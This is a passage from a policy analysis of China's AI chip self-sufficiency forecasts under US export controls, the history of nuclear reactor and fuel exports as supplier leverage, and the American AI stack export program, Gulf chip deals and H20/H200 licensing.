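Huawei's growth is a reason to be cautious about pessimistic forecasts of its chip production. In September 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted that a memory shortage would limit Huawei to 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026, according to American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*. IDC's count covers all of Huawei's accelerators, not just the 910C, so it doesn't directly refute the prediction, but it suggests the shortage was less severe than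 analysts expected.

Memory is still a serious weakness for China. Accelerators need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. The Chinese company CXMT has begun making HBM3, a generation that South Korean suppliers began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

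China also lacks factory capacity for advanced processors. An analyst says in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* that SMIC, the main Chinese chip manufacturer, is running at 98 percent of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek have to wait more than a year for the latest chips. Morgan Stanley expects China's output of advanced wafers, the silicon discs from which factories cut chips, to grow from about 8,000 a month in 2025 to 42,000 in 2028, but only to 50,000 by 2030. The bank thinks about half the chips will work by then, according to VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc sẽ tự chủ 76% chip GPU AI*.

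Lithography machines, which print circuits onto wafers, are probably the hardest part to replace. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that the most advanced chips require, and it can't sell them to China. Chinese factories instead use its older deep ultraviolet machines, which produce fewer working chips at advanced sizes. American Compass reports that 70 percent of ASML's sales of the older machines in 2024 went to China.

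Chinese toolmakers held 26 percent of their home market in 2025, and Goldman Sachs expects them to reach 38 percent in 2028, according to UDN's *陸國產算力帶動 德銀估：DeepSeek在華為昇騰上毛利率達80%*. China could therefore make nearly all its own AI chips and still depend on foreign machines to make them. Suppliers could use that dependence to slow the growth of Chinese production, although they couldn't take back machines already in China.

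China is closer to self-sufficiency in running models than in training them. In December 2026, DeepSeek published about two hours of data from its own service, in which Huawei's Ascend 950DT generated text at 42 percent of the speed of an Nvidia Blackwell chip. The chips' specifications would suggest a larger gap. But a Deutsche Bank analyst cited by UDN says that training the largest models still requires leading chips from abroad.

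China's official targets for domestic chips are ambitious. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* says that China wants at least 70 percent self-sufficiency in semiconductors by the end of the decade. In June 2026, *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (James 2026) reported a draft plan for a network of data centers using 80 percent domestic chips, and warned that limited chip production could delay it beyond 2028. But Rasser and Wolf noted in 2022 that China had fallen well short of the domestic chip targets it set in 2015.

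### The forecast of 90 percent by 2028

World Journal's *瑞銀：中國算力大爆發 國產AI晶片市占2028年上看88％* reports a UBS forecast from November 2026 that domestic suppliers could account for 88 percent of the AI chips sold in China in 2028. This forecast is the source of the widely repeated claim that they could meet up to 90 percent of China's demand by then, but it measures share of sales, not share of demand. UBS expects Chinese companies to ship 5.5 million accelerators in 2028, still 20 to 30 percent below estimated demand. If the demand estimate covers all accelerators, domestic chips would meet 70 to 80 percent of demand.

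Other forecasters use different measures and reach different dates. *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (Tom's Hardware) reports the most optimistic forecast, from the research firm TrendForce. *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing's tech push* (The Business Times) reports a lower Morgan Stanley estimate than VnEconomy does. The slowest forecast, in Li's *China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand* (2026), covers advanced chips of all kinds.

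| Forecaster | Measure | Earlier level | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce | Domestic share of high-end AI chip sales | 45% in 2025 | Nearly 90% in 2026 |
| UBS | Domestic share of accelerator sales | About 40% in 2025 | 83% in 2027, 88% in 2028 |
| JPMorgan | Share of AI infrastructure needs that domestic chips meet | About 40% in 2025 | About 80% in 2028 |
| Morgan Stanley, in The Business Times | Self-sufficiency in AI chips | 42% in 2025 | 70% by the end of the decade |
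| Morgan Stanley, in VnEconomy | Self-sufficiency in AI GPUs | 33% in 2024 | 76% in 2030 |
| Forecast reported by Li | Self-sufficiency in advanced chips | Not given | 66% in 2035 |

A high market share can be a sign of scarcity. If China blocked all foreign chips, the domestic share would rise to 100 percent even if Chinese companies made no more chips than before. TrendForce raised its forecast of the domestic share for 2026 from about 50 percent to nearly 90 percent in well under a year, while American controls and Beijing's policies were pushing Nvidia and AMD out of the market. These shares also count chips rather than computing power, and leave out what Chinese companies rent abroad.

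Growth in output is a better guide to whether the gap will close. UBS expects yearly shipments of Chinese accelerators to rise from 1.7 million in 2025 to 10.4 million in 2030. Press reports put this growth at 72 percent a year, but the figures imply about 44 percent. At that rate, if American computing power doubled every year, Chinese chips would also have to improve by about 39 percent a year to keep the gap in domestically made computing power from growing. China could therefore become self-sufficient in chips without catching up with the United States.

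UBS thinks the shortage will be worst in 2026 and 2027, ease from 2028 and roughly end by 2030 if production problems clear up, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】瑞銀證券：中國國產AI加速卡市場2030年或達約2萬億元* (2026). If so, denial would have its greatest effect just before the date OpenAI has set for an automated researcher, and would lose much of that effect two decades before 2050.

### Whether denial speeds up self-sufficiency

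ITIF, a Washington think tank that supports controls on chipmaking tools but opposes broad bans on chips, argues that denial has sped up China's progress by giving Chinese companies a stronger incentive to replace American suppliers and a protected market in which to do it. In 2019, TSMC made Huawei's Ascend 910 in Taiwan. After American restrictions, Huawei moved production to mainland China, and by 2022 it was making a slightly better version there.

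Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing had already decided to replace foreign chips. American Compass, which wants to ban all sales of advanced chips to China, says that China "already has the motive to close that gap" and that American sales would provide the means. ITIF's own figures help their case. The Chinese government created a chip fund of 139 billion yuan in 2014, eight years before the first chip rule, and added 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024.

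The reply is stronger on the government's intentions in 2014 than on what followed, because the United States also began denying technology to China before 2022. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* cites the first Trump administration's 2019 decision to cut Huawei off from American technology. The second chip fund dates from the same year, so it can't show what Beijing would have done without such pressure.

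Beijing and Chinese companies may also have wanted different things. When the Trump administration again allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 in 2025, Chinese companies ordered 700,000, and Beijing then told them to stop. Without the American controls, Beijing would have had to choose between letting its companies buy Nvidia chips and slowing its own AI industry. The controls made that choice easier. After the November 2026 rule, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance began moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers, and Tencent is considering moving as much as half of its budget.

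But Chinese manufacturers can't immediately turn money and orders into chips when SMIC is nearly full and most of CXMT's new memory doesn't work. Sources told Reuters that Chinese factories couldn't keep pace with the new demand, and that Chinese cloud companies' total spending on AI would probably slow. Controls on finished chips give Chinese manufacturers more customers, but those manufacturers will find it harder to serve them if they can't buy tools. The argument that denial backfires is therefore much stronger against controls on chips alone than against controls that also cover tools.

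Even if denial backfires, it may be worthwhile for a few years. In another illustration, a leader that keeps selling has ten times its rival's compute, and the rival's relative growth factor is 1.25. If the leader stops selling, the ratio doubles to 20, but the rival invests more at home and its relative growth factor rises to 1.5. With denial, the leader is further ahead for the first 3.8 years and less far ahead after that. The gap closes after 7.4 years instead of 10.3. With these numbers, denial would be the better policy for someone who expects the decisive event in 2028, but not for someone who expects it in 2050.

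Several kinds of evidence could help to show how much denial speeds up self-sufficiency.

- **Goods that nobody denied.** If Chinese suppliers replaced foreign ones just as quickly in products that China could freely buy, denial probably added little. American Compass cites solar panels and electric vehicles, in which China became dominant while Western companies were eager to do business there. A closer test would compare advanced chips with the older chips that the controls leave alone.
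- **What happens when sales resume.** Brookings reports that Chinese companies had not bought a single H200 by mid-May 2026, despite American approval, because Beijing objected. Beijing later withheld permission for about 600,000 of them to enter from Hong Kong. This suggests that renewed sales won't reverse China's course. It doesn't show that Beijing would have refused the chips in 2021, before years of controls had taught it not to rely on them.
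- **Production after November 2026.** If CXMT's share of usable memory and SMIC's capacity grow faster than analysts predicted before the rule, that would support the argument that denial backfires. If only the domestic market share rises, it would not, since shutting out foreign chips has that effect by itself.

A Chinese scholar who advises the government on AI told The Straits Times that he would rather see the American curbs as "giving us a window period to grow ourselves". His optimism is some evidence that denial strengthens China's resolve, but CXMT's yields and SMIC's new capacity will be better evidence of whether that resolve is enough to overcome the curbs.

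## What a supplier gains by selling nuclear fuel and reactors

A supplier that refuses to sell gives the buyer a reason to make the product at home. Nuclear suppliers have tried to avoid this by selling reactors and fuel but not the plants that make the fuel. If this works, the buyer gets electricity without needing a plant that could also make bomb material, and the supplier gains money and influence.

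### How a sale creates leverage

Before an American company can export a reactor, the US government must have a cooperation agreement with the buyer's government, called a 123 agreement after the section of the Atomic Energy Act that requires it. The buyer accepts safeguards and agrees not to enrich or reprocess American material without US consent. The consent requirement also covers plutonium that forms in an American reactor, so it can apply for decades after the sale.

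A country that buys a reactor has to keep buying fuel for it. Most power reactors run on enriched uranium, and their operators replace roughly a third of it every year or two. In *The Rise of the Autocratic Nuclear Marketplace*, Miller and Volpe (2022) write that a reactor lasts forty or fifty years and that many countries also need foreign help with maintenance and used fuel. Miller had earlier found no clear link between nuclear energy programs and weapons. Here he and Volpe examine what suppliers gain from the trade, including the ability to threaten to stop it.

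How much the threat hurts depends on how soon the buyer could replace the supplier. Let V be the value of the electricity that a reactor produces each month, S the number of months it can run on the fuel it already has, and T the number of months the buyer would need to get fuel elsewhere. If T is greater than S, a cutoff costs the buyer about:

V × (T − S)

A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90 percent of the time produces about 657,000 megawatt-hours a month, worth about $33 million at $50 per megawatt-hour. If its operator has fuel for 12 months and needs 30 months to find a new supplier, a cutoff stops the reactor for 18 months and costs about $590 million in lost output. If another supplier can deliver within a year, the cutoff costs almost nothing. A buyer can weaken the threat of a cutoff by stockpiling fuel or finding a second seller.

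Cheap fuel also makes a domestic enrichment plant hard to justify. A plant that fuels one large reactor must do about 25 times as much enrichment as one that makes the uranium for a single bomb each year. Kemp thought the smaller plant might have cost $20 million, so simple scaling gives about $500 million for the larger one. If the buyer could get the same enrichment abroad for $25 million a year, its own plant would take 20 years to pay for itself, even if it cost nothing to run. A government might still build one because it feared a supply cutoff or wanted the option of making a bomb.

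These two benefits conflict, because a supplier that uses its leverage reminds every buyer that foreign fuel is unreliable. The United States supplied Iran's research reactor in Tehran under the shah, and the reactor started up in 1967 on American fuel. The United States stopped supplying fuel after the 1979 revolution. In 2009, when the reactor was running short of fuel, Iran held talks on exchanging some of its uranium for foreign fuel, but the talks failed. In February 2010 Iran began enriching uranium to nearly 20 percent, saying that the reactor needed it. Iran may have wanted to do this anyway, but the lack of foreign fuel gave it a civilian justification.

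### American terms from 1953 to 1978

In a speech to the United Nations in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed sharing peaceful nuclear technology, a policy that became known as Atoms for Peace. Within a few years, the United States had signed cooperation agreements with forty countries. According to Miller and Volpe, Eisenhower's main aims were to counter Soviet propaganda, strengthen alliances and attract new partners. Preventing the spread of weapons was a secondary purpose of the sales.

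The US government made American reactors attractive by subsidizing them. It spent about $65 billion, in 2015 dollars, on reactor research from 1950 to 1975. It also sold fuel at a discount, and its Export-Import Bank helped finance foreign sales. By 1970, American companies had built or started building power reactors in eight foreign countries. These reactors needed enriched uranium, and for years the United States was almost the only country outside the Soviet bloc that could supply much of it.

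In 1974 the United States gave up part of this advantage without meaning to. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the enrichment plants, had sold all their capacity and stopped accepting new orders. It also treated some signed contracts, including Brazil's, as conditional. President Ford wanted to expand capacity, but Congress blocked him. A foreign utility planning a reactor could no longer count on American fuel, however good its government's nonproliferation record.

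Doubts about American fuel supplies gave Brazil's generals a respectable reason to want the enrichment plant in their 1975 deal with West Germany, though they had other reasons too. Western Europe also bought elsewhere, and by 1977 the Soviet Union was providing most of the European Community's enriched uranium, a market that had once belonged to the United States.

Congress deliberately restricted nuclear exports with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. After India's nuclear test in 1974, it wanted stricter terms than the White House did. The act required buyers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, including those unrelated to American exports, and to get American approval before reprocessing American-supplied fuel. Existing customers had about two years to comply, so the act could change the terms of contracts signed in the 1960s.

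Stricter terms work best if every supplier demands them, and the other suppliers did not agree to require safeguards on all facilities until the early 1990s. In 1976, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger warned the Senate that more restrictions could "reduce the influence we are now able to bring to bear" against proliferation. By the end of 1980, President Carter's top adviser on nonproliferation was reporting much the same result, saying that allies resented the new policy and no longer considered the United States a reliable supplier.

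### Why the United States lost the market

The American share of reactor exports outside the communist countries fell from 86 percent in 1970–73 to 39 percent in 1978–80, according to older research that Miller and Volpe cite. In 1980 the GAO (then the General Accounting Office) could not determine how much American export policy had contributed to the decline overall, but it concluded that the policy was a significant reason American companies had lost contracts in Brazil and Iran.

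The 1978 act can't have caused either loss, because both countries had chosen West German reactors by 1976. The closed order book and the tougher negotiations that followed India's test are more likely explanations. American companies were also losing business at home. Their plans for new nuclear plants in the United States fell from 125 in 1974 to two by 1984, largely because tighter safety standards had raised construction costs. With so little domestic work, they would probably have lost foreign sales even under looser export rules.

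The United States never recovered its position. Construction has started on 33 foreign-supplied power reactors since 2000, by Miller and Volpe's count. The United States supplied four of them, while Russia and China supplied 19. All four American reactors went to China, and Westinghouse, which built them, also agreed to hand over their technology.

Miller and Volpe give two reasons for the change. First, both superpowers wanted to sell reactors to win friends during the Cold War. After 1991 the United States had no equal rival and less reason to sell them, while Russia came to see reactor sales as a fairly safe way to compete with a stronger country. Second, autocratic governments can support a nuclear industry for decades without much regard for public opinion. American opponents of nuclear power could use courts, elections and Congress, but Soviet opponents had few such means until the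 late 1980s, when political reforms and the Chernobyl accident led to protests that stopped the industry's expansion there too.

Russia has used state support to win recent reactor contracts. It offered Hungary a $12 billion loan that covered the full cost of a new plant, and lent Bangladesh 90 percent of the cost of another, with 28 years to repay. Russia also takes back used fuel from reactors it builds abroad, which relieves the buyer of a waste problem and removes the plutonium. It lent Belarus $10 billion for a plant close to the Lithuanian border, a location that made little economic sense, and then increased its military presence nearby.

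The argument about autocracy is less convincing than the evidence that Russia subsidizes its exports. Miller and Volpe study only two countries in detail, and the Soviet collapse would have hurt Russian exports in the 1990s with or without political freedom. South Korea and France, both democracies, have built reactors abroad since 2000. Both have state-owned nuclear companies, which Miller and Volpe agree should help a democracy compete. State ownership may therefore matter more than autocracy.

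### Four buyers under American pressure

In the 1970s and early 1980s, the United States used nuclear supplies to pressure several governments. The results varied with what each buyer needed and where else it could get it.

| Buyer | What it needed from the United States | What else it could do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, 1976–77 | Reactors, enriched fuel and defense | Very little, since few governments recognized it | Stopped reprocessing work, then resumed it in secret |
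| South Korea, 1975–76 | Loans, future fuel and defense | Buy from France and Canada, until both sided with Washington | Gave up a French reprocessing plant |
| India, 1978–82 | Fuel for one power station | Buy from France or perhaps the Soviet Union | Refused safeguards on all its facilities |
| South Africa, 1975–82 | Fuel for a research reactor and a power station | Enrich its own uranium or buy in Europe | Built nuclear weapons |

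Taiwan was the most dependent, as its officials acknowledged at the 1977 meeting that Miller describes. But the research reactor that worried American officials had come from Canada and ran on natural uranium, so an American fuel cutoff would not have stopped it. Taiwan dismantled its reprocessing laboratory because the threatened cutoff covered its power stations, which needed American fuel.

About ten years later, Taiwanese scientists were again working secretly on plutonium separation. The United States learned about it from Chang Hsien-yi, a senior scientist and CIA informant who defected in January 1988. Washington then made Taiwan shut the research reactor down. American leverage was strong enough both times, but the United States could use it only after discovering what Taiwan was doing.

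South Korea's first American power reactor was still under construction in early 1976, so the United States had no regular fuel supply to cut off. It could threaten future fuel, loans and the alliance. South Korea had been about to become less dependent on the United States by buying Canadian reactors, which use natural uranium and need no American enrichment, and a French plant to extract plutonium from their used fuel. American pressure on both suppliers blocked this plan.

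India depended on the United States only for the fuel at Tarapur, a power station near Bombay with two American reactors. The United States had agreed in 1963 to supply the fuel for thirty years. India's other power reactors followed a Canadian design and used natural uranium. The 1978 act required India to put all its nuclear facilities under safeguards to keep receiving fuel. India refused, so the United States was supposed to stop the shipments.

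Carter decided to send the fuel anyway, and the Senate let him by 48 votes to 46. The Soviet Union had recently invaded Afghanistan, and Carter wanted good relations with India. Senator Frank Church argued that India might turn to the Soviet Union if the United States withheld the fuel. India also claimed that it would be free to reprocess the used fuel at Tarapur if the United States broke the contract, so Washington could have lost the controls it already had by cutting off supply.

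In 1982 the Reagan administration got around the act by arranging for France to supply fuel to Tarapur instead. India tested nuclear weapons again in 1998. In 2008, at American urging, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule that buyers must accept safeguards on all their facilities, thirty years after the United States first made that demand of India.

South Africa had its own uranium and announced in 1970 that it had developed an enrichment process. The United States stopped fueling South Africa's American research reactor in the mid-1970s and later withheld enriched uranium for Koeberg, a French-built power station near Cape Town. South Africa enriched its own fuel for the research reactor. For Koeberg, it bought uranium in Europe, and the Reagan administration also arranged French supplies. The American cutoff left Washington with little else to withhold, though it didn't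 cause South Africa to start enriching uranium. South Africa built six nuclear weapons, then dismantled them around 1990 as its security improved and apartheid was ending.

These cases suggest that fuel gives a supplier leverage over a buyer with no other source of fuel. They can't show how much fuel mattered by itself, because Taiwan and South Korea also relied on the United States for their defense, while India and South Africa did not.

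Choi (2012), in *Nuclear Supply Dynamics*, adds that a supplier without competitors can also be careless. He compares supplies to India, South Korea and North Korea in the 1960s and 1970s. Canada and the United States competed for India's business and accepted weak safeguards. The Soviet Union had almost no competition in North Korea, but it paid too little attention to the risk because the market was unimportant and it trusted its political influence. Choi thinks moderate competition, as in South Korea, is safest because suppliers watch one another. He has only one case for each level of competition, and the three buyers differed in many other ways, but the North Korean case shows that a monopoly is not enough to prevent a bomb.

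### Fuel banks and dependence on Russia

A fuel bank is meant to make buyers less afraid of a cutoff. The IAEA owns one, a reserve of 90 tons of low-enriched uranium at a plant in Kazakhstan. That is enough to fill one large reactor or refuel it about three times. The American investor Warren Buffett offered $50 million to start the reserve, governments contributed about $100 million more, and the first deliveries arrived in 2019.

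An IAEA member can buy from the reserve if a political dispute interrupts its normal supply and it can't get fuel on the market. It must also have safeguards on all its nuclear material and no unresolved questions about diversion. A supplier that stops deliveries over, say, a trade dispute therefore loses some of its leverage, because the buyer can turn to the reserve. But a buyer in breach of its safeguards can't use the reserve, so the supplier keeps all its leverage. A supplier interested only in nonproliferation would want something close to this arrangement.

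The bank could help only one or two countries at a time. It also stores uranium as a chemical compound that a manufacturer still has to turn into fuel assemblies, the bundles of rods that go into a reactor. Assemblies differ between reactor designs, and for a long time only Russia made them for most Russian-designed reactors.

Ukraine shows how long it can take to replace such a supplier. It tested its first Westinghouse fuel assemblies in 2005 but did not load the company's fuel into one of its smaller Russian-designed reactors until 2023, though it was not in a hurry for most of that time. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine stopped buying Russian fuel and relied on its stocks and on Westinghouse. Several EU countries with Russian-designed reactors have also turned to Westinghouse, even though Russia kept delivering their fuel after the invasion. Finland canceled a reactor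 it had ordered from Russia.

The United States itself now depends on foreign suppliers for enriched uranium. Its last American-owned enrichment plant closed in 2013, although a European-owned one still operates in New Mexico. In 2023, American reactor operators got about a quarter of their enriched uranium from Russia. Congress banned these imports in 2024 but allowed waivers until the end of 2027, because the operators could not replace so much fuel at once. In November 2024, Russia announced restrictions on sales to the United States. Washington can still withhold reactors, parts and its consent to reprocessing, but it has much less fuel to offer or withhold than it did in 1970.

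### The 2026 agreement with Saudi Arabia

The United States signed a 30-year nuclear cooperation agreement with Saudi Arabia in July 2026. The kingdom has no power reactors, so V in the formula is zero and the United States has no electricity supply to threaten. Saudi Arabia also has other potential sellers. Khaleej Times' *US says it reaches nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that the kingdom had long said it could turn to China or Russia. Secretary of State Rubio has defended the agreement partly as a way to keep those countries out of the Saudi program, according to WPXI's *Trump's Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote*.

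The terms of the US-Saudi nuclear deal are looser than those the United States got from the neighboring United Arab Emirates, which renounced enrichment and reprocessing in its 2009 agreement. Supporters call that commitment the Gold Standard. The Cato Institute's *Three Problems with the US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) objects that Saudi Arabia has not made the same commitment. It also cites a September 2026 American intelligence assessment that Saudi Arabia has not ruled out building nuclear weapons. The crown prince has said the kingdom would get them if Iran did.

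Under the agreement, the two governments would spend two years studying whether an enrichment plant made commercial sense before Saudi Arabia could get one, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026). War on the Rocks' *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought* (2026) adds that the study must consider the risk of proliferation. The study also covers conversion, the step that prepares uranium for enrichment. Saudi Arabia could not enrich uranium beyond 5 percent unless the United States agreed after a separate study.

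With American approval, the limit could rise to 20 percent. Enriching uranium to that level takes about nine tenths of the work needed to make it weapons-grade. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) calls this path to enrichment especially worrying because Saudi Arabia has refused the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors more power to look for undeclared nuclear work. The United States instead negotiated a bilateral safeguards arrangement that appears to cover only the sites where the two countries cooperate, which would leave out a secret plant elsewhere.

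In AP's *US and Saudi Arabia sign new nuclear agreement that could pave way* (2026), Alexander Bollfrass of the International Institute for Strategic Studies called the US-Saudi deal "a revolutionary new approach". He meant this as criticism. Washington was willing, at least in theory, to transfer highly sensitive technology with less oversight than usual. Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA, has said the inspection terms are satisfactory even without the Additional Protocol.

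The case for the agreement depends on what Saudi Arabia would do without it. China or Russia could probably offer reactors, and Russia could add a cheap loan. But both countries belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose guidelines since 2011 have asked members to sell enrichment technology only to countries with the Additional Protocol or an approved regional alternative. If they followed those guidelines, the United States would be offering Saudi Arabia a possible route to enrichment that its rivals would not. An American agreement with a two-year study and a 5 percent limit might be the safer outcome if China or Russia ignored the guidelines.

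In early December 2026, the Senate was about to vote on a resolution to block the agreement. *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (Zengerle, 2026) quotes the resolution's sponsors, who called the agreement "a starting gun for a nuclear arms race". WPXI expected a close vote. The agreement can take effect after December 14 unless both houses vote against it, and Trump could veto their resolution. He has said he won't complete the deal unless Saudi Arabia establishes relations with Israel, although the agreement's text doesn't include that condition.

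If the agreement takes effect, other buyers may want the same terms. The United Arab Emirates has the clearest claim, because its 2009 agreement lets it ask to renegotiate if the United States gives another Middle Eastern country a better deal.

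## What a supplier gains by selling the American AI stack

Saudi Arabia wants American AI chips and reactors, and the Trump administration is willing to sell it both. Chips are one layer of the AI stack, which also includes data centers, software, models and applications. The United States hopes that selling the stack to countries such as Saudi Arabia will bring in money, win influence and keep Chinese suppliers out. It has also approved some chip sales to China, although these can help China catch up.

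### Full packages for third countries

Trump signed the order behind the export program, the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), on July 23, 2025. Its stated aims are to extend American leadership in AI and to "decrease international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries". The order told the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies, called consortia, to offer foreign buyers complete AI systems. Each package has to cover five layers:

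1. hardware and infrastructure, such as chips, servers, storage and cloud services
2. systems for moving and labeling data
3. AI models
4. security for those models
5. applications for particular uses, such as health care or farming

The government can support a package with loans, loan guarantees, equity investments and insurance against political risk. The administration's AI Action Plan, quoted in IAPS's *Promoting the Stack*, gives a role to the Export-Import Bank, which also helped finance American reactor exports during the Cold War. Under the plan, deals have to meet US-approved security requirements.

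Commerce set the detailed rules in April 2026 in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). An American company has to lead each consortium. No member can come from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China, and no package can include a Chinese open-weight model. American content should normally make up at least 51 percent of the hardware's value, though Commerce can approve a package that falls short. The threshold could be difficult to meet for packages built around Nvidia chips, because TSMC makes most of those chips in Taiwan.

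The rules also make an exception for buyers who want to use their own country's technology. A foreign company can supply the AI models or most of the hardware for a package sold in its home country if Commerce decides this serves the American national interest. The exception may attract customers who don't want to depend entirely on American companies, but the United States could also lose those customers more easily.

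The International Trade Administration announced that Commerce had received 78 applications by July. In November, Commerce chose 33 consortia, led by 19 companies including Microsoft and IBM. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* explains that selection gives a consortium access to government support but doesn't award it an export contract. American officials will present the packages to foreign buyers, and the consortia can get faster license reviews and referrals for government financing. From November 30, companies could also apply to form a consortium for a single deal. According to IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, these consortia only have to supply the layers the deal requires.

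The number of consortia is a poor measure of what the United States gains, because Microsoft and IBM were selling their products abroad long before the program existed. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue that the administration should use the program as economic statecraft rather than to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. Commerce's rules partly reflect this aim, since applicants must identify their foreign competitors and have a stronger case if American support could sway a buyer choosing between American and Chinese technology. But Commerce can approve a package for any foreign market, including one where no Chinese company is a serious competitor.

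Selling one layer of the stack also doesn't guarantee that the buyer will use the others. Each consortium has to offer all five layers, but a customer can choose to buy only some. A foreign government could buy American chips and then run a Chinese model on them, perhaps because the model is free.

Competition from China is probably stronger in models than in chips. If UBS is right that Chinese chipmakers will still fall short of domestic demand in 2028, they may not have many chips to export before then. Beijing could still send some abroad for political reasons. But a country that can't buy enough American chips in 2027 may have to wait or make do with fewer, rather than turn to Huawei.

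### Chip deals in the Gulf

The largest deals so far are between governments. The U.S. Department of Commerce has authorized exports of advanced chips to the companies G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. On November 23, 2026, it agreed to allow exports of up to 300,000 chips to Qatar through 2028 (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). QAI, Qatar's national AI company, can receive up to 100,000 of them, and the other 200,000 are for data centers that American companies operate there.

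Commerce values the chips at tens of billions of dollars. It describes the deal as a follow-up to the economic partnership that Trump and Qatar agreed on in May 2025. Commerce values that partnership, which includes Qatari investment in the United States, at $1.2 trillion. Money is therefore a large part of what the United States expects to gain.

In return for the chips, Qatar must accept security conditions like those in earlier Gulf deals. Restrictions on physical access make it harder to remove and resell the chips, and restrictions on remote access limit who can use them over a network. "Know Your Customer" rules require operators to find out who their customers are, so that a Chinese company can't easily rent computing power through a front company. BIS monitors compliance.

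These conditions are meant to keep the chips from helping China. They don't by themselves give the United States leverage over Qatar. That leverage depends on how much Qatar would suffer if American supply stopped, which in turn depends on who controls the chips. Washington could order the American operators to stop serving a Qatari customer. It has less power over chips that QAI already owns, though it could withhold repairs, software updates and later deliveries. So its leverage over QAI is probably greatest before most of the chips have been delivered. A reactor supplier's leverage, by contrast, grows once the plant is running and the country depends on its electricity.

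G42 is the best example of a company that changed its behavior to keep access to American technology. In late 2023 it said it was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not keep working closely with both the United States and China. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company the following April. American officials had been worried about G42's links to China, and they could offer it chips that China couldn't match. This suggests that chips can give a supplier real leverage, at least before the buyer has received them.

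### The H20 and H200 decisions

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the United States restricted sales of its faster chips in 2023. Nvidia's H100 is about three to seven times as fast as the H20, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*. But the H20 has enough memory to be very useful for running models. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, thought in July 2025 that the H20 was much better than anything Huawei could make.

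The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 over national security concerns and allowed them again in July. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the reversal was linked to a trade agreement with China on rare-earth magnets. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from chip sales to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. will get a 15% cut of Nvidia and AMD chip sales* (2025). Trump had first asked for 20 percent. Beijing then told Chinese companies to stop buying H20s.

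In December 2025 Trump approved sales of the H200, a much better chip, and raised the government's share. He wrote on social media that 25 percent would go to the United States, as Roll Call (2026) reported. The following month, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill to restrict such sales.

Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) quotes the main conditions of BIS's January 2026 rule on case-by-case licensing. The seller has to show that the exports won't reduce the chip production available to American customers and that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers. An independent laboratory in the United States also has to test the chips. The first condition protects American AI laboratories' supply, and the screening makes it harder for others to get the chips through an approved buyer. None of these conditions lets the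 United States take the chips back or requires the buyer to keep using American software.

The government's share of the revenue could also give it a reason to approve sales it should refuse. Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, said the 15 percent arrangement might lead the United States to "risk national security for the sake of tax revenue". He also thought it was probably an unconstitutional tax on exports.

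A 25 percent charge also weakens the case for selling. If Nvidia raises its price to cover the charge, Huawei's chips become more attractive to Chinese buyers. If Nvidia pays the charge itself, it has less money for research. By contrast, when the United States wanted other countries to depend on its reactors in the 1950s and 1960s, it subsidized the reactors.

### Why so few approved chips reached China

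From December 2025 through May 2026, Commerce approved the sale of 879,000 Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips to Chinese companies, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that sellers had requested. The House Foreign Affairs Committee released the 879,000 figure on the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*.

But in July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told the same committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far". Shepardson and Freifeld report that he called the number "very few".

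Both statements can be true because a license only gives a company permission to sell. After Commerce issues one, the Chinese company still has to place an order, the seller has to meet the license's conditions, and Beijing has to let the chips in. By May, Commerce had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, but Nvidia had not delivered any. Beijing had objected to the purchases, and it later withheld permission for H200s to enter from Hong Kong. Nvidia has since said it has stopped shipping H200s to China.

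The two figures also cover different chips, because Kessler was speaking only about the H200. AMD could have delivered many chips without contradicting him, although there is no sign that it did. IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia accelerators in the Chinese market in the first half of 2026, and if Kessler was right, nearly all of them were other models or had reached China without a license.

The licenses are better evidence than the deliveries of what Washington was willing to sell, though the effect on the American lead depended on what was delivered. If all 879,000 chips had been H200s and had reached China, they would have provided as much computing power, measured by TPP, as about 386,000 of Nvidia's B200s. That is more than the whole Qatar deal would provide if Qatar bought B200s. The lead did not shrink by that much, mainly because Beijing kept the chips out.

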